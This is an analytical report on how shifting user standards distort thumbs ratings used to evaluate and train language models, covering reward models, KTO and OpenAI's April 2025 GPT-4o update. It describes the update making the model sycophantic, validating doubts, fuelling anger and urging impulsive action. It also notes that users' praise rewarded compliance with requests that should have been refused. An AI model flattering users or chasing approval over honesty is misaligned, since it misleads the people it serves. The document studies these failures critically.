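Repeating the same questions to detect a change in a model requires knowing how much its answers vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a version with itself first and stating the smallest change the test could detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did the first of these for the older GPT-3.5. When they ran the same version twice on survey questions, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did. Between the two versions, 27% changed, which is too large a difference to be chance.

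The provider can also separate changes in the product from changes in its users by keeping a small random group on the old version for a few weeks. Suppose 80% of ratings were positive before an update, and afterwards 72% are positive among people with the new version and 77% among those still on the old one. The product accounts for the five-point difference between the groups. The other three points come from something that affected both groups, such as harder questions or higher standards, and re-rating old answers would show which.

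This kind of comparison works for a planned update that reaches everyone, but not for a rare fault. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests and makes a positive rating 20 points less likely, the average falls by only 0.16 points. Detecting that reliably would take nearly a million ratings in each group. If the provider records which server produced each answer, it can compare the affected answers with the rest, using fewer than a hundred ratings of each.

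## Training on thumbs ratings when the standard moves

AI companies also train new models on users' ratings. If users' standards rise, their harsher ratings could change how the next assistant answers, as well as how the current one scores.

### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI described how it uses thumbs ratings after an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals that teach OpenAI's models how to behave. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

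The April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting excessive agreement. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the shift worse. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

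In this account, users rewarded agreement and would have done so even if their standards had never changed. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were favourable, and a rising standard can't explain them, because people who rate two versions during the same period should have the same average standard. OpenAI launched the update because of these results, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

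Afterwards, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test could show that people tire of flattery, but it would also give them time to get used to a better model. In the worked equation S = 0.9P − 0.2E, a one-point improvement raises satisfaction by 0.9 at first, but by only 0.7 once expectations catch up. Ratings would fall after the launch either way, so OpenAI would have to look at the answers to tell which was happening.

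### What a reward model learns from old and new thumbs

A reward model can learn from thumbs by predicting the probability that an answer will get a thumbs-up. Suppose that this probability is

P(thumbs-up) = σ(q − r)

where q is the quality of the answer, r is the user's standard, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. An answer that exactly meets the standard gets a thumbs-up half the time. The values in the table are invented.

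| Answers | Quality q | Standard r | q − r | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, rated last year | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| New model, rated this year | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The new model is better, but fewer of its answers get a thumbs-up. Suppose a company pools the ratings from both years and trains a reward model on them without dates. The reward model fits the ratings best by scoring the old answers at 1 and the new ones at 0.5. An assistant trained on those scores would move back towards the old model's answers.

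The reward model learns a difference equal to the change in quality minus the change in the standard, here 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the standard had risen as much as quality, both models would have got 73%, and the reward model would have learned that they were equally good.

A full reversal, in which ratings fall as quality improves, is probably rare. For the standard to rise by 1.5 points while quality rose by only one, expectations would have to rise by 6.75 points, because the satisfaction equation adds only about 0.22 points to the standard for each point of expectation. In Chatbot Arena, the rises in quality and in the standard seem to have roughly cancelled out, since the overall share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed while models improved. A reward model trained on such votes would fail to capture much of the progress. It might capture more if users had also begun asking harder questions,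 because a reward model takes the question as input and can adjust for its difficulty.

The reversal also requires that nobody rates the old model this year. If the old model is still available, this year's users give its answers a thumbs-up σ(1 − 1.5) = 38% of the time, and the new model's 62% of the time. These rates correspond to scores of −0.5 and 0.5, which differ by 1, the true difference in quality. A reward model that accounts for the date of each rating can therefore recover the improvement if people rate both models during the same period.

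Some overlap helps even without dates. If half of the old model's ratings come from each year, its average is 55%, below the new model's 62%, so the reward model ranks the two correctly but underestimates the difference between them.

### When a side-by-side choice removes the standard

As expectations did in the satisfaction equation, the standard cancels when a user compares the two answers directly. She prefers the new answer with probability

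σ((2 − r) − (1 − r)) = σ(1) = 73%

whatever her standard is. Reward models trained on such choices learn only from the difference between the two scores, so votes from different years can go into the same dataset.

The voter's standard can still affect comparisons if she sees the models' names, as the experiments with labels suggested, or if she can vote "both are bad." If she accepts or rejects each answer independently, she rejects both 3% of the time when r = 0 and 23.5% of the time when r = 1.5. A company that discards those votes loses information about the questions that assistants handle worst. If it counts them as ties, the better answer's average score falls from about 72% to 68% as r rises from 0 to 1.5.

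Problems also arise when a company builds pairs out of thumbs by matching an answer that got a thumbs-up with one that got a thumbs-down. With last year's rating of the old answer and this year's rating of the new one, two kinds of usable pair can result:

- The old answer got a thumbs-up and the new one a thumbs-down, with probability 0.73 × 0.38 = 0.28.
- The new answer got a thumbs-up and the old one a thumbs-down, with probability 0.62 × 0.27 = 0.17.

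The old answer therefore wins 62% of these pairs, but it would win only 27% of direct comparisons. The two ratings in each pair reflect different years' standards, even though the pair looks like a relative judgment. If both ratings came from the same year, the new answer would win 73% of the pairs, exactly as in a direct comparison.

Genuine side-by-side choices can also become less useful over time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained reward models on successive batches of these choices. A model trained on data up to September 2024 matched the annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on the September batch of saved conversations, but only 56–58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would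 score 50%.

The annotators probably hadn't changed their minds. A later reward model, trained on all the batches up to December, scored 74.2% on both the September and December batches, which would have been hard if annotators had come to prefer what they used to reject. More likely, the new batches contained different kinds of conversation and reply. Nie and colleagues attribute the batches' compatibility to keeping their annotation guidelines almost unchanged. A company can't do the same with a thumbs button, because users get no guidelines.

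### Training on thumbs with KTO

Training on pairs needs two answers to the same question, but a thumbs rating usually concerns one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people value an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. A rater's expectation is also a reference point, but KTO's reference point comes from the model being trained and raters have no effect on it, so KTO doesn't adjust when their expectations change.

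For a question x and an answer y, KTO calculates

w = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. A positive w means that training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z0 is the average of w over the answers the model itself would give. Statisticians call this average the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

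- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(w − z0))) for a desirable answer
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z0 − w))) for an undesirable answer

where λ_D and λ_U are the weights on the two kinds of answer, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. For example, let both weights and β be 1, w = 1.5 and z0 = 0.5. The loss is 0.27 if the answer is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable. Training lowers the loss by making a desirable answer more likely relative to z0, or an undesirable one less likely. A crude change that raised w and z0 together would achieve nothing, so the model has to learn what makes the desirable answer good.

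Calculating z0 exactly would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question and averaging w over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" describes the reference point, z0, as the reward a person expects, and assumes that people judge an answer in relation to every answer the model could have given. But the formula for z0 contains only probabilities from the model being trained and the reference model, so it gives the same value for a new user and a veteran, and for ratings from 2023 and 2026. If users become harsher, more answers get labeled undesirable, and z0 does not adjust.

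At the start of training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so w and z0 are both zero and every label pushes equally hard. The net push on a group of answers is then proportional to its share of thumbs-up minus its share of thumbs-down. In the worked example, this difference is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 for the old model's answers and 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 for the new model's, so KTO encourages the old answers nearly twice as strongly if the data contain equal numbers of both. If this year's users had rated the old answers, the difference would have been 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24, and KTO would have discouraged those answers.

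Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting examples so that desirable ones count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as undesirable ones. This can offset some general harshness, because each thumbs-up gets more weight as thumbs-ups become rarer. But if a company pools the data, this method treats last year's and this year's ratings alike. Applying it to each year separately would remove evidence of real progress too, since a year of good answers would get the same balance as a year of poor ones.

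KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned, such as a thumbs-down on an answer it now favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled examples, though it may also stop the model from learning from difficult examples. It protects less against a rising standard, which changes many labels at once, including those used at the start of training.

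In their tests, KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that trains on pairs of answers, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. However, they made their labels by splitting up pairs, marking the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. Raters had chosen between the answers side by side, which had already removed their standards from the labels, so the tests don't show how KTO performs on thumbs ratings collected over years. Researchers still use KTO. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for code and keeps the same reference point.

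### Noise and bias in user feedback

Random mistakes do less damage than a moving standard. If one user in ten presses the wrong button, the rates in the example become 68% and 60% instead of 73% and 62%. The difference shrinks but keeps its direction, and more ratings make it easier to measure. When the standard moves, more ratings give a more precise estimate of a misleading difference.

Noise in the judgments of Meta's annotators did little harm in training and mainly made progress harder to see. Three people judged each pair of replies. Reward models trained on every judgment, including the conflicting ones, agreed with unanimous verdicts 70.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% for models trained only on unanimous verdicts and 66.8% for an untrained model. When Nie and colleagues tested the models on single judgments instead, training seemed to make almost no difference.

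Thumbs also have biases that more data can't remove. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions and found four problems:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the bot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a predictor learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and goodbyes are common, so a predictor learns to reward flattery.
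- The ratio of positive to negative reactions depends on the activity, such as romantic role-play or image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the activity.
- A predictor can also rely on how pleased the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

For these reasons, Nie and colleagues use predicted thumbs ratings only to help choose which of several candidate replies to include in the training data, not for reinforcement learning.

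The predicted thumbs-up scores rose between versions 7 and 12 of the chatbot, but this doesn't show that more users pressed the button. A predictor's scores reflect the standard of the people whose reactions it was trained on, even if later users are harder to please. High scores can also mislead for other reasons. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in a test with real users, a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%.

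The share of thumbs-up ratings for successive releases would be better evidence, especially if users rated an old model alongside the new one. Neither Meta's report nor OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update give those figures.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used KTO to train two small models to imitate answers that users had praised in their messages and avoid answers they had complained about. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks in the table, and WildBench has the harder questions.

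| Model and benchmark | Before training | After KTO on LMSYS conversations | After KTO on WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.33 | 24.29 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.01 | −18.81 | 11.72 |

Mistral, which started from lower scores, mostly improved, while Vicuna got worse on the harder questions. One likely reason is that people praise answers for the wrong things. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Approval partly rewarded compliance, as it did with the GPT-4o update.

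Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underrate feedback because automated judges miss the improvements it brings. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, such as leaving out a safety condition in a database command. Two models tried to improve the flawed answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, and the smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

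Yet when a strong language model compared the larger model's two versions of each planted-error answer, it preferred the one written without feedback more often (37.8% against 27.2%, with the rest ties). Even when only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked it just 54.6% of the time. In real conversations, the figure was 34%. Liu and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, so they may have missed some improvements.

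The results on real conversations are less reliable, because the model used to check whether an answer had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers and didn't train a model on the feedback. Unlike written feedback, which can explain what to change, a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong.

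They also found that a lot of feedback reflects what one person wants, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the real complaints and corrections should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. A user who gives the recipe a thumbs-down may have no objection to it as an answer to the original question. Training on such ratings may teach the model to avoid good answers.

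### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Training on old ratings assumes that people would give the same ratings again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated seven research ideas and then another seven, typically about three weeks later. An AI system had generated six of the ideas in each set. The seventh was a human-written idea based on a recent paper, and it was the same both times. Participants didn't know an idea would be repeated.

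The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. If standards had risen, its score should have fallen, but the increase was too uncertain to show that the group had become more lenient. The study gives clearer evidence of inconsistent individual ratings than of rising standards, since one person's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be confidently attributed to anything other than chance.

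Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the first set of ratings, then used it to choose each participant's six new ideas from a pool of 100. The AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. When the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

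They conclude that the gain didn't survive the correction. That fairly describes the estimate, but the interval includes the original gain of 0.29, so all of it may have been real. The correction subtracts the change in each person's rating of one repeated idea. The reported figures imply that these changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so subtracting them added a lot of noise. On average, 2.78 of the six AI-generated ideas also appeared in both rounds, and these roughly 175 additional repeated ratings could make the correction more precise.

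The result was similar without those repeated ideas. The raw gain was 0.57 points, and the corrected gain of 0.12 was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much qualities such as originality and clarity counted towards the overall score.

They recommend including repeated items in every round of ratings and reporting how consistent raters are. This would be much easier for an AI company than for a study with 63 participants. If 100,000 people each rated one repeated answer, individual inconsistency would almost disappear from the average.

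### Should training correct for a higher standard?

A change in the standard is a nuisance if the purpose of training is to teach a model which answers are better, as the example of the two models shows. But the standard also contains information that a company needs. Suppose two answers to a medical question are both dangerously incomplete. A side-by-side choice identifies the less incomplete one, but a reward model trained only on such choices can't detect that neither is good enough. An assistant needs to detect this to decide whether to reason for longer, search for more evidence or say that it doesn't know. If users have started to rely on assistants for more serious work, their higher standard reflects what the product now has to do.

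A company can use both kinds of information by converting old ratings to the current standard. In the example, the old model's answers got a thumbs-up 73% of the time last year but would get one only 38% of the time now, compared with 62% for the new model's answers. The converted ratings keep the two models in the same order and show that even the new model disappoints more than a third of the time. The conversion requires people to rate some old answers again, or another fixed reference such as the frozen models that Chen and colleagues used.

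The conversion assumes that the standard rose by the same amount for every answer, which wouldn't be true if users were checking answers more closely. Suppose users used to judge two answers to have a quality of 2, one honest and one with an invented reference. If they now notice the invention and judge that answer to be 0.5, they prefer the honest one σ(1.5) = 82% of the time, up from 50%. This change also affects side-by-side choices, and a company shouldn't correct for it, because the older ratings were mistaken and the new ones should replace them.

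A company also shouldn't treat every change in approval as a guide to what users need. In April 2025, people liked an update that OpenAI soon decided was bad for some of them. If users had come to expect more agreement and begun rating honest disagreement lower, training on older ratings converted to the newer standard would have made the assistant more flattering.

Users' needs can also change when they start using an assistant for something else. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Adjusting old ratings can't show what makes a good answer to questions people rarely asked when they gave those ratings. OpenAI would need new ratings for that, and probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, since someone seeking personal advice may not know for months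 whether it was good.
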